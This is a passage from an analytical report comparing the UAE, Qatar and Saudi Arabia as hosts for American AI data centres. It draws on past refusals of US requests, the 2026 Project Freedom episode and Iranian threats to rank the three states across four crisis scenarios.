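The oil embargo should worry an owner of compute most, because the Saudi government used an American company against the United States. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off sales to the United States for arming Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. Abu Dhabi acted on 18 October, two days before Saudi Arabia, and Qatar followed within days. At the time, four American oil companies held three-quarters of Aramco, which produced nearly all Saudi oil. Riyadh ordered Aramco to stop shipments to the United States, including fuel for the American armed forces, and its American managers obeyed. The companies would probably have lost the oil fields if Aramco had refused. American engineers at a Gulf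 data centre also work under local law, and a host could order them to drop a customer or shut down a cluster.

The Saudi government, though, took over Aramco in stages and paid its American owners, rather than seizing it. It held a quarter of the company at the start of 1973, 60% in 1974 and all of it by 1980. The embargo is also more than fifty years old, and none of the three states then relied on American air defences as they do now.

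The American departure from Prince Sultan Air Base hardly counts as a refusal. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, called it a "mutual agreement" (Garamone, 2003, *U.S. aircraft leaving Saudi Arabian base*). The aircraft had been enforcing a no-fly zone over southern Iraq, which the invasion of Iraq made unnecessary. The Saudi government publicly opposed the invasion, yet about 200 coalition aircraft flew from the base at the height of the war. In 2026 the Saudi government similarly allowed what it had publicly ruled out.

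In October 2022 the Biden administration asked Saudi Arabia to delay a cut in oil production by a month, until after the American midterm elections. The Saudis refused, and OPEC+, the group of oil exporters that they lead with Russia, cut its production targets by 2 million barrels a day. Biden promised "consequences", but none of any importance followed. Saudi leaders may have concluded that they can refuse an American president with little risk.

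The UAE restricted American strikes from Al Dhafra in February 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that American aircraft could no longer attack targets in Iraq or Yemen from the base without telling Emirati officials first. The Emiratis wanted to avoid retaliation by Iranian-backed groups such as the Houthis, who had killed three people in Abu Dhabi two years earlier. American commanders moved fighters and drones to Al Udeid because Qatar had set no such limits. Qatar had also begun hosting the American regional air command when the command left Saudi Arabia in 2003.

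The war in Sudan is better evidence of how reliable Emirati assurances are. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a militia that Washington has accused of genocide, have fought Sudan's army since 2023. A panel of UN experts said reports that the UAE was arming the RSF through Chad were credible, but the UAE denies it. In December 2024 the White House told Congress that Abu Dhabi had promised to send no weapons. A month later two Democratic lawmakers, Chris Van Hollen and Sara Jacobs, said the administration had since told them that the UAE was still supplying weapons. Washington did not press very hard, and Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner during the dispute. But if the lawmakers were right, an Emirati promise to keep Chinese customers off American chips would also need checking, as Emirati assurances about the suspected Chinese site at Khalifa port did.

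Washington requested some of the conduct for which critics now fault Qatar. Qatari officials say Hamas opened its office there in 2012 because the Obama administration wanted an indirect channel to the group. In November 2024, after Hamas rejected proposals to release hostages, American officials told reporters they had asked Qatar to expel the group's leaders. Qatar suspended its mediation and denied that it had closed the office for good. Washington dropped the demand once it needed a mediator, and by December Qatar was mediating again with American support. A ceasefire followed in January 2025.

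Qatar has also held another country's property. In September 2023 the United States let $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil revenue move from South Korea to accounts in Doha as part of a prisoner exchange. Iran could spend it only on humanitarian goods. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, American officials said that Qatar had agreed not to release the money. Qatar withheld Iran's money because Washington asked, which might reassure an American company, since the pressure came from its own government. It would be less reassuring if Washington wanted to cut off that company, or if another government had gained more influence in Doha.

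### Project Freedom

On 3 May 2026, nearly four weeks into the ceasefire with Iran, Trump announced that American forces would start guiding stranded merchant ships out through the Strait of Hormuz the next morning. He called the mission Project Freedom. Destroyers, fighters, drones and surveillance aircraft were to protect the ships along a narrow corridor free of Iranian mines, according to EnterpriseAM's *Renewed Iran hostilities strain Saudi-US relations*.

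The mission depended on access, basing and overflight, meaning permission to operate in other countries, fly from their runways and cross their airspace. NBC reported, in an article republished by Hiru News, that Saudi Arabia and Jordan mattered most for basing, Kuwait for overflight, and Oman for overflight and naval supplies. Two American officials told NBC that Saudi Arabia had barred the mission's aircraft from Prince Sultan Air Base and from Saudi airspace. Holliday (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Saudi Arabia Blocked Trump's Effort to Open the Strait of Hormuz* that more than 100 aircraft were taking off when the Saudis refused. Kuwait reportedly refused as well.

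Trump spoke to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman on 4 May, the first day of the mission, and again over the next two days. Vice President JD Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and two presidential envoys also called the Saudis. Ynet's *Saudi pressed Trump to halt naval Hormuz mission* (2026) attributes these details to a New York Times report. Trump paused the mission on 5 May, after about 36 hours. Two ships had passed through the strait by then, although the White House had promised hundreds, according to New Lines Magazine.

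Saudi Arabia opposed the US operation in Hormuz because "it felt it would just escalate the situation and would not work", a Saudi source said in AFP's *Saudi banned US use of bases, airspace for Hormuz operation* (2026). Saudi officials feared more attacks on their oil, most of which was now shipped from the Red Sea, where the Houthis could attack it. They had already urged Trump to ease his blockade of Iranian ports and return to negotiations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, Saudi Arabia clashed during Iran war over Operation Project Freedom*.

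The Saudis had good reason to expect retaliation. The Emirati port of Fujairah was struck on 4 May, as the mission began. But the refusal did not protect the kingdom for long, and from July the Houthis were attacking it daily.

### Where the accounts conflict

Washington and its allies disagree about how much warning the Gulf governments received. Officials told NBC that the announcement surprised and angered the Saudi leadership, but a White House official said that "regional allies were notified in advance". Both could be true if Washington told the Saudis shortly beforehand without asking for their agreement. The New York Times found that nobody had consulted them. A Middle Eastern diplomat told NBC that the Americans announced the mission first and coordinated with Oman afterwards. When NBC asked a Saudi source whether the announcement was a surprise, he replied only that things were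 "happening quickly in real time".

The Saudi refusal explains the pause in Project Freedom better than Trump's account does. American officials described the refusal to NBC, The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times, and Saudi sources confirmed to AFP that the kingdom had blocked the flights. Trump never blamed Saudi Arabia. He presented the pause as a chance for diplomacy and claimed "great progress" in talks with Iran, according to Business Standard's *Denial of airspace by Saudi Arabia made US to halt Project Freedom*. The talks produced no agreement until the middle of June.

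The scope of the Saudi ban is harder to establish. i24NEWS's *Trump forced to halt ‘Project Freedom’* describes a total suspension of American access to Prince Sultan. AFP's Saudi sources said the ban covered only this mission and that American forces could still use the bases and airspace for other purposes. NBC's officials described a ban on flights for the mission, but they also said Trump stopped the mission to regain access to Saudi airspace. If the ban had been as narrow as the Saudis claimed, stopping the mission would have gained him nothing. Riyadh had reason to play down its refusal, and American officials had reason to blame an ally for a failed mission.

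### The interceptor threat

Saudi Arabia and Kuwait lifted their restrictions within days, and the administration was considering restarting the escorts, Seligman (2026) reported in *Gulf States Lift Restrictions that Blocked U.S. Operations*. American and Arab officials told Holliday, who reported it in July, that Saudi Arabia backed down because the White House had threatened to withhold interceptors the kingdom needed against Iranian missiles and drones.

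In Ynet's summary of the New York Times report, the crown prince instead refused to back down and Washington shut the mission down. Both accounts could be true if the crown prince restored access only after Trump stopped the escorts. The calls continued on 6 May, the day after the pause, which supports this. A Saudi source told Al-Arabiya on 8 May that the kingdom had not allowed the use of its airspace for offensive operations, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency. That denial does not rule out defensive escorts, but it was a response to reports that Saudi Arabia had reopened its bases for action against Iran.

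The refusal most likely lasted about four days, and the threat probably helped to end it, but only after the refusal had served its purpose. Reports of the threat come from unnamed officials. The White House said in response that Trump takes his regional partners' views seriously and makes the decisions himself. The Pentagon declined to comment, and Riyadh did not reply.

By July American officials were considering a smaller force in Saudi Arabia and a larger role for countries that had helped more during the war. Rubio had just visited the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain but not Riyadh. Israel Hayom's *US weighs military pullback from Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Saudi officials took this as a calculated snub. The administration denied that it was one, and Rubio met the Saudi foreign minister in Bahrain. His visit to Kuwait weakens the theory that he was punishing governments for the May refusals,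 because Kuwait had reportedly refused too.

Washington has not visibly carried out the threat to withdraw. None of October's troop cuts were in Saudi Arabia.

The threat over interceptors may have hurt Washington more. Even before the war, the Middle East Institute described Saudi Arabia as having "much-reduced faith" in American protection, although the kingdom still wanted more of it. The New York Times reported that by July Saudi officials doubted that Washington would protect them or show good judgement in a future conflict. In August the kingdom signed its joint defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan. Nobody has shown that the May threat led to the agreement, but a government has an obvious reason to look for other suppliers when its main one has threatened to withhold interceptors.

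### The UAE and Qatar in the same months

Before the war, the Gulf governments said publicly that they would not let American forces attack Iran from their territory. Holliday reports that Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states "quickly allowed" such attacks after Iran began firing at their cities, airports and energy plants. Some later attacked Iran themselves.

| | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
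| American use of bases and airspace | Allowed after Iran attacked; refused for Project Freedom; apparently restored within days | Probably allowed after Iran attacked; one weak report of a ban on new strikes in mid-May | Probably allowed after Iran attacked; no reported refusal |
| Its own attacks on Iran | A number of strikes, including on drone and missile sites | Dozens of airstrikes, starting in the first days | None reported |
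| Joined the appeal to Trump in mid-May | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The UAE took the risk that Saudi Arabia tried to avoid. It began attacking Iran so early that the Saudis complained to Washington that the attacks made energy sites in the region more likely targets. The Saudis wanted the Americans to persuade the UAE to join Saudi diplomatic efforts instead, Arab officials told The Wall Street Journal.

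It is unclear whether the UAE later restricted American forces. IBTimes UK's *Major Setback for US* claims that in mid-May Saudi Arabia and the UAE "firmly denied" Washington the use of their territory and airspace for strikes on Iran, which left Al Dhafra unavailable. The article names no Emirati official as a source and relies partly on an Instagram post. A ban on new attacks during the ceasefire would be consistent with The Wall Street Journal's reporting and would resemble the limits the UAE imposed in 2024, but a ban throughout the war would contradict that reporting. In July the Commerce Department rewarded the UAE for its help in the war, so any ban probably did not trouble Washington for long.

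The three governments' joint appeal in mid-May is more credible because Trump confirmed it himself. He said he had postponed an attack planned for that Tuesday after the leaders of Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar asked him to wait for negotiations. Even the government that had done most against Iran wanted to avoid another round of fighting.

Other appeals followed. On 1 August Trump backed off another attack and said that allies in the region had the outlines of a deal to reopen the strait (Madhani, 2026, *Trump backs off from new strikes on Iran*). Gulf leaders met him again in New York on 22 September, while he was deciding whether to "annihilate" Iran's regime. *Gulf leaders meet Trump with two fears* (Al Lawati and Anderson, 2026) reports that they feared both a wider war and a reduction in American protection. In November Gulf officials were phoning Washington again. They expected Iran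 to answer a new attack by hitting power plants, desalination plants and undersea cables, according to WFTV's *Mideast nations ramp up efforts to avert all-out war*. A data centre would need at least power and cables to serve customers abroad.

Qatar's part in Project Freedom was small. Trump called the emir only after the mission had begun, and the Qatari statement on the call stressed de-escalation. Neither Qatar nor the UAE was among the countries NBC listed as having the bases and airspace that mattered most to the mission. Saudi Arabia therefore faced a choice in May that the other two mostly did not, so the fact that they didn't refuse is only weak evidence that they would have agreed.

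### From airspace to data centres

Fear of Iranian retaliation would be an important reason to refuse Washington compute, as it was for refusing airspace. Saudi Arabia blocked Project Freedom because it expected Iran to retaliate against the kingdom. Iran has already threatened the Gulf's AI data centres, and it could also offer to spare a country that shut down its American one. A government that closed its airspace in May to avoid an attack would have the same reason to accept.

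The host would lose more by accepting that offer, though. Saudi Arabia gave up little when it kept American aircraft out, since it thought the escorts would fail and was already exporting most of its oil by another route. If it shut down an American data centre, it would lose the rent, and it might lose future chips and the confidence of other foreign investors. It would also probably break a contract, whereas governments usually keep the right to decide which foreign military missions fly from their soil, though the terms of the American agreements with the three states are secret.

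No host touched American-owned property in the six disputes on record since 1974, but that is limited reassurance. A government that interfered with American property in one dispute out of four would still have about an 18% chance of not interfering in any of six (0.75⁶). The six disputes also involved three different governments, and none was about American property. The embargo was about Israel, but Saudi Arabia used an American-owned company because the company controlled the oil. If AI became as important as oil was then, a host in a dispute with Washington could use an American data centre in the same way.

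A refusal that lasted as long as the Saudi one would do limited damage even in a takeoff. Suppose that a host cut off all of an owner's research compute for four days while capability was doubling every four weeks. The formula from the start of the report gives

2^((4/7)/4) ≈ 1.10,

so a rival that had been level would end up about 10% ahead. If the host controlled only a quarter of the owner's compute, the rival's lead would be about 2.5%. The greater danger is that a host might expect to end the dispute on better terms than before, and do it again.

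Washington could use the interceptor threat to shorten such a dispute. The threat apparently worked in days, much faster than holding back future chips would. But the White House made it to support its own military operation, during a ceasefire. It might not do the same for a company that had lost power if nobody could prove the outage was deliberate.

Project Freedom also suggests what a refusal might look like. New Lines Magazine observes that American allies have learned to disagree with Trump in private, give procedural reasons and avoid a public quarrel. Saudi Arabia did much of this in May, when a deputy minister posted that the kingdom supported "de-escalation and negotiations efforts" and left anonymous sources to discuss the blocked flights. The UAE's denials over Sudan fit the same pattern. A host that wanted to limit an American company's compute would probably also do it quietly,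 by delaying a permit or prolonging an inspection of the power supply. The company would need its own power meters, staff on site and a second source of information about the grid to tell a refusal from a fault.

American behaviour also matters. Trump announced a mission that depended on Saudi airspace without first getting Saudi agreement, and the crown prince refused within a day. During an AI takeoff, Washington might announce just as suddenly that data centres in the Gulf must cut off certain customers or move their most valuable work to the United States. A ruler who learned of this from social media could retaliate against the nearest American asset, even if its owner had done nothing wrong.

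The refusals are much weaker evidence of whether a host would take compute for itself. In most cases the government wanted to avoid an attack, protect its oil income or keep a channel to an enemy of Washington. Using another company's chips might make any of the three more powerful, which using another country's runway would not have done. The closest precedent is Aramco, which the Saudi government took over in seven years and paid for, but a government in an AI takeoff might be less patient.

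## How the three compare in four kinds of crisis

Suppose an American company runs the same 200-megawatt data centre in each country: one outside Abu Dhabi, one outside Doha and one at Oxagon on the Saudi Red Sea coast. Only the Abu Dhabi site is close to existing. The rankings are judgements based on the three governments' records, and some of the gaps between the countries are small.

### Beijing presses the host

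In a confrontation between the United States and China, perhaps over Taiwan, Chinese diplomats could ask each ruler to shut American companies out of their data centres until it ends. The main danger is that a ruler agrees. A ruler who wanted to offend neither side might instead let Chinese engineers look at the machines, which would be a leak.

The UAE would probably resist the demand best, followed by Saudi Arabia and then Qatar. G42 gave up its Chinese investments when it had few American chips, and the UAE now has much more access to those chips to lose. Saudi Arabia could redirect its oil faster than Qatar could replace its Chinese gas buyers, but a gas boycott would also hurt China, so the gap between the two is small.

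The UAE has also made more promises to Washington. It joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, in January, and in November it was one of nine American partners that pledged to protect sensitive AI technology, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). CSIS also lists Qatar as a signatory of Pax Silica, but not Saudi Arabia. These pledges were easy to make and would matter little in a confrontation.

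If Beijing wanted to gain access to the chips instead of shutting them down, the UAE would lose its lead. In 2025, the Emirati government's online services ran on a cloud from the Chinese company Tencent, and Huawei was helping the Saudi government build a data platform, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. Saudi Aramco's venture capital arm had also joined a $400 million investment round in Zhipu, a Chinese AI company. Qatar has fewer ties of this kind.

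Analysts disagree about whether the UAE or Saudi Arabia is more exposed to Chinese spying. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* argues that Saudi Arabia left a channel open by keeping Huawei in its 5G network, while Abu Dhabi closed that channel when G42 broke with Chinese companies. G42's break did not close it for the whole country, because the Emirati operator Etisalat also chose Huawei for 5G. June Park told EnterpriseAM that the two countries do not differ clearly in their ties to China. The UAE has an American export control officer who works with local authorities against smuggling, and Park said it was unclear whether the Saudi company Humain had a similar arrangement. The UAE and Saudi Arabia therefore rank equal at keeping Chinese spies out, behind Qatar.

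### Renewed war with Iran

Destruction matters most in this crisis, which could come soon. Trump has suggested he will restart the offensive if there is no deal by New Year, according to a Europa Press report relayed in ENTER.CO's *Irán amenaza con atacar los Data Centers de IA de EE. UU*. In October, Mohsen Rezaei told Iranian state television that more than $2 trillion of US-linked technology infrastructure in the region was at risk. The major AI projects under construction across the Gulf are worth more than $100 billion, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Rezaei also claimed that Iran had not yet targeted such assets, although its drones had damaged Amazon's data centres in March.

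Iran is also pressing the hosts to refuse support to AI companies involved in attacks on it. In late October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish governments that help such companies, and told them to provide "No finance, equity, land, and energy". A frightened host could comply by cutting a data centre's power. In May, media linked to the Revolutionary Guards demanded that foreign companies operating undersea cables obtain Iranian permits, pay tolls and give repair contracts to Iranian firms, according to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. One of the main cables between Asia and Europe lands in all three host states.

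Saudi Arabia ranks first because a drone from Iran would need six hours or more to reach Oxagon. The UAE and Qatar rank about equal behind it. Iran attacked the UAE far more often than Qatar and has threatened Stargate UAE by name. But Qatar's heavy equipment can arrive by sea only through the Strait of Hormuz, and its government is more likely to seek a separate understanding with Iran, which shares its main gas field.

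Suppose, for illustration, that in a renewed war the chance of destruction is 40% in the UAE, 30% in Qatar and 15% at Oxagon in Saudi Arabia, and the chance of refusal is 5%, 20% and 15% respectively. An owner could then expect to keep 57% of its compute in the UAE, 56% in Qatar and 72% in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi site would remain the best choice unless the chance of a Saudi refusal rose above about a third. The Project Freedom episode makes a refusal quite possible, but a third seems too high for a demand that would ruin Riyadh's reputation with foreign investors.

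Saudi Arabia's advantage will not be available this winter because the first buildings at Oxagon are still under construction. Sites in Riyadh are closer to Iran than Oxagon is and within reach of the Houthis, whose attacks have already forced Saudi Arabia to postpone its main annual investment conference.

### An order from Washington

The American government might order companies to pause frontier AI work, move it to the United States or hand it over. Trump made a smaller threat of this kind on 20 November, when he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries. He then said they could if they paid "a tremendous tax", and added that he had not yet told his own officials. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he named a planned site in Finland and gave no date or details. Three days later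 the Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 200,000 chips for American-operated data centres in Qatar.

Only Congress can impose taxes, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* points out, and Democrats will control both houses from January. The president also did not specify whether the penalties would cover existing sites, according to Business Today's *‘Tremendous tax’*. But if the administration wanted to bring the work back to the US, it could instead use export rules, which it can change in days.

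If the company agrees with Washington, it can shut down its machines remotely. But G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, so if OpenAI left, G42 would have a quarter of a million H100-equivalents without a tenant and would want a new one quickly. An order to seize the compute would be harder to carry out than a shutdown, because American marshals cannot enter a building in Abu Dhabi without Emirati consent.

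An American AI company that wanted to escape an order from Washington would have to leave the United States altogether, even if a Gulf ruler were willing to shelter it. Otherwise, its executives, staff and bank accounts would mostly still be in the United States. A 2018 law called the CLOUD Act also lets American courts demand records that American companies hold on foreign servers. Of the three countries, the UAE would be the best choice for a company seeking shelter, because it has the most chips and its leaders would gain a great deal from a frontier AI company that depended on them. Saudi Arabia would come next, since it has refused American presidents before with few consequences.

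For this reason the ranking measures how well each host would let Washington and the company carry out the order. Qatar is first, the UAE second and Saudi Arabia third. Qatar withheld $6 billion of Iranian money when Washington asked it to, the closest any of the three has come to giving up control of something valuable at American request. The UAE stopped work on the suspected Chinese site at Khalifa port, but later reports suggested that construction had resumed. The Saudi government refused American requests to delay oil cuts and to use its airspace. Confidence in this ranking is low, partly because Washington has asked Qatar for less.

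### The host wants a share of the model

Suppose the company has a model far ahead of its rivals' and runs it in the Gulf. The ruler offers to keep the power on if his government receives a copy. The company could lose more if it hands over a copy and the model leaks than if it refuses and loses power.

Assume that the takeoff will last another 20 weeks and the company's nearest rival is 26 weeks behind. If the company says no and the host cuts off a fraction *f* of its compute for the whole period, it loses 20*f* weeks of progress. If it hands over a copy that has a 10% chance of reaching the rival, the expected loss is 2.6 weeks. The company does better to say no as long as

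20*f* < 2.6, or *f* < 13%.

The 10% is invented. The calculation also leaves out two further reasons to refuse, which are what the host might do with the model and the likelihood that it would make another demand. An owner that never placed more than about an eighth of its compute under one government could therefore usually refuse that government's demands, even under threat.

A ruler could also ask for less than a copy of the model, such as guaranteed use of it on machines the company controls. Gulf governments already have a financial stake in the industry. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund is also an investor, EnterpriseAM reports. No Gulf investor owns the 5% that would require Anthropic to disclose the holding. Stakes like these give a government profits but no control, and in a takeoff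 it might care much more about control than profits.

The UAE would be the most likely to make the demand effectively. Its national security adviser controls the landlord of the largest site, and the country has researchers who could use a stolen or surrendered model. A university in Abu Dhabi has already built a reasoning model, K2 Think, on top of a Chinese one. Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions but less to work with, and its takeover of Aramco suggests that it would ask for a growing share over time. Qatar would be the least likely to make the demand, because Qai is a year old and the country's main model project, Fanar, concentrates on Arabic.

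An agreement signed in advance to keep local officials out of the data centre might help a little. Since 2019, Estonia has kept copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. An American company could ask a Gulf host for the same terms. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that asking any country to host data it cannot see is "a big ask". A ruler willing to demand an AI model by threatening to cut the power would probably break such an agreement too, though he would have to do it openly.

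The rankings for the four crises, with the evidence that decides each, are as follows.

| Crisis | Main route to loss | Ranking | Deciding evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing presses the host | Refusal | 1. UAE 2. Saudi Arabia 3. Qatar | G42 gave up Chinese investments for American chips, while Qatar relies heavily on Chinese gas buyers | Low to moderate |
| Renewed war with Iran | Destruction | 1. Saudi Arabia 2. UAE and Qatar, level | Oxagon is well over 1,000 km from Iran, the other two sites under 300 | Moderate for first place, low for the rest |
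| Order from Washington | US cutoff | 1. Qatar 2. UAE 3. Saudi Arabia | Qatar withheld Iran's $6 billion when asked, and Saudi Arabia refused its airspace | Low |
| Host wants a share of the model | Refusal, then leakage | 1. Qatar 2. Saudi Arabia 3. UAE | G42 is the landlord and probably owns the chips at the largest site | Low |

### The best and worst case for each state

The UAE's supporters can point out that it fought beside the United States, gave up Chinese partners and is close to opening a large site, while Saudi Arabia and Qatar have mostly made announcements. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American investors, according to Just Security. That would put G42, Stargate UAE's landlord, under American law and might improve the UAE's position in a dispute over a model. But G42 does not yet have a new ownership structure,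 and the UAE did not visibly give up anything in its relations with China or Russia in return for the July export rule.

The case against the UAE includes the damage Iran did there and doubts about the Emirati government's honesty. According to the German broadcaster DW, the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly downplayed or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes. An owner with its own staff and sensors would know what had happened to its own building, so this kind of dishonesty matters more for promises about who else is using the chips. The owner might have to take Abu Dhabi's word on that, and the dispute over arms for Sudan is a reason to doubt it.

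Saudi Arabia has the most space, two coasts and enough oil income to survive the loss of any one customer. It also paid for Aramco instead of confiscating it, which it could have done. American companies are still investing there. Microsoft planned to open a Saudi cloud region in November, and Amazon plans up to 50 megawatts of AI capacity by 2028, according to EnterpriseAM. Both projects are small compared with Stargate UAE. Most of the kingdom's safety advantage comes from a coast where nobody yet runs a large AI site.

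Project Freedom, the 2022 oil cut and the new pacts with Pakistan and Turkey support the case for distrusting Riyadh. Having other protectors makes it easier for the kingdom to refuse Washington, but also to refuse Beijing. Its refusals of Washington so far have concerned its own oil and airspace. Except in the 1973 embargo, it has not used American property against American interests.

Qatar's main attraction as a host is its dependence on the United States. It has few people, a large American base, an executive order promising protection and no AI company strong enough to take over the machines. It could also use its contacts in Tehran to ask Iran to leave a data centre alone. But this argument relies on American forces that are shrinking, and Qatar's reliability as a host to AI companies has been tested less than the others'.

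In the worst case, Qatar could be isolated as it was in 2017, but with the Strait of Hormuz also closed. Critics also argue that a country friendly with Hamas and Iran should not guard American secrets. Washington requested some of those contacts, and no public evidence links them to technology theft. Qatar's geography is a stronger objection than these relationships, and the country can do little about it.

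### Changing the weights

A simple score shows how much the overall ranking depends on which crises an owner fears. A state gets two points for ranking first in a crisis, one for second and none for third, and two states that tie for second get half a point each. A crisis that the owner fears more than the others counts three times.

| What counts most | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
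| All four crises equally | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Physical survival (war with Iran counts three times) | 4.5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Political compliance (American order counts three times) | 5.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Resisting Beijing's demand for a shutdown (counts three times) | 7.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Keeping Chinese spies out (replaces the shutdown demand, counts three times) | 3 | 4.5 | 10.5 |

Each state ranks first for some owners, depending on which threats worry them most. An owner worried mainly about missiles should prefer the Saudi coast, and one worried mainly about Washington's orders should prefer Qatar. An owner worried mainly about China should prefer the UAE if they think Beijing would try to shut the machines down, and Qatar if they think it would try to break into them. In a takeoff a break-in seems more likely, because a stolen model would help China more than an American outage would.

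Qatar's lead when the four crises are weighted equally means very little. If the UAE ranked second and Qatar third in a war with Iran, all three would have four points. The scores also count narrow and wide gaps the same, and Qatar ranks first in two crises partly because it has less compute, less ambition and a shorter record. An owner that needs 200 megawatts in 2027 may also find them only in the UAE.

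### What analysts have concluded

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute has been the most persistent defender of Gulf hosting. In May he argued that Iran had struck Amazon to make companies hesitate about the UAE, and that the attempt had failed. In July, *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (Soliman, 2026) rejected the claim that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory. Soliman told EnterpriseAM that Ukraine had shown how to do it under constant threat from Russia. Ukraine is a weaker precedent for AI compute than he suggests, because its government protected much of its data in 2022 by copying it to servers abroad. A company could protect model weights that way, but not chips.

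Soliman also expects the ties between American cloud companies and the Gulf to outlast a change of party in Congress. At a Carnegie Endowment conference in May, he argued that prolonged indecision in American policy could slow AI development and investment. At the same event, Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress saw Washington's slow chip approvals as a sign of doubt about whether these partnerships served American security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026).

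Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of Carnegie oppose the projects more directly. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025) argued that the United States should not replace its old dependence on the region's oil with a dependence on its data centres. The war strengthened their case on physical risk. Winter-Levy told EnterpriseAM in October that data centres were "soft targets" that anyone could find on Google Maps, and that protecting them made the economics of building in the Gulf look worse. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND, who worries more about theft, told Transformer, an AI news site, that companies should expect securing model weights to be much harder if they build abroad.

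Several analysts take a middle position and accept Gulf data centres with limits. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, recommends partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres. She would keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and suggests Australia and the United Kingdom as trusted partners for frontier work. Under this approach, a Gulf ruler could demand less in a dispute over a model, though a finished model serving customers from Abu Dhabi would still be physically there. In a takeoff, companies with spare chips in the Gulf might find it hard to keep their best research at home.

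CSIS became more cautious after the attacks. Before the war, it predicted that compute would bind Washington to the Gulf more tightly than American strategy reflected, and it warned about attacks on data centres. Its later paper, *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, concluded that the strikes had ended foreign investors' assumption that the Gulf was an unusually stable place to invest.

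Yasir Atalan of CSIS offers the most practical response to that problem in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute. He wants governments to classify data centres, their power supplies and cable landing stations as one system of critical infrastructure. He also recommends layered defences against drones, and backup capacity in neighbouring Gulf states and in countries such as India, Singapore and the United States. Some Gulf clients have already asked Indian data-centre companies to host more of their work, and India received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts in a couple of weeks.

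His plan suits banks and government services better than frontier AI. A bank needs a few spare servers, but an AI company needs a spare cluster, and someone has to pay for it while it sits idle. Regional backup also requires the three governments to trust one another with sensitive data. Saudi Arabia and the UAE blockaded Qatar less than a decade ago, and fell out with each other over Yemen last December. Backup outside the region avoids that problem and would also help if the host itself caused the outage.

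None of these analysts ranks the three states by how they would behave in a crisis. Egan discusses the UAE and Saudi Arabia together and leaves Qatar out of her six priority partners. Atalan largely treats the Gulf as one region, and Soliman usually does too. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* compares all three on AI strategy and use of Chinese technology, but not on whether they would keep an American data centre running. Brookings has promised a framework for comparing countries and types of AI work in a series of papers due by about May 2027.
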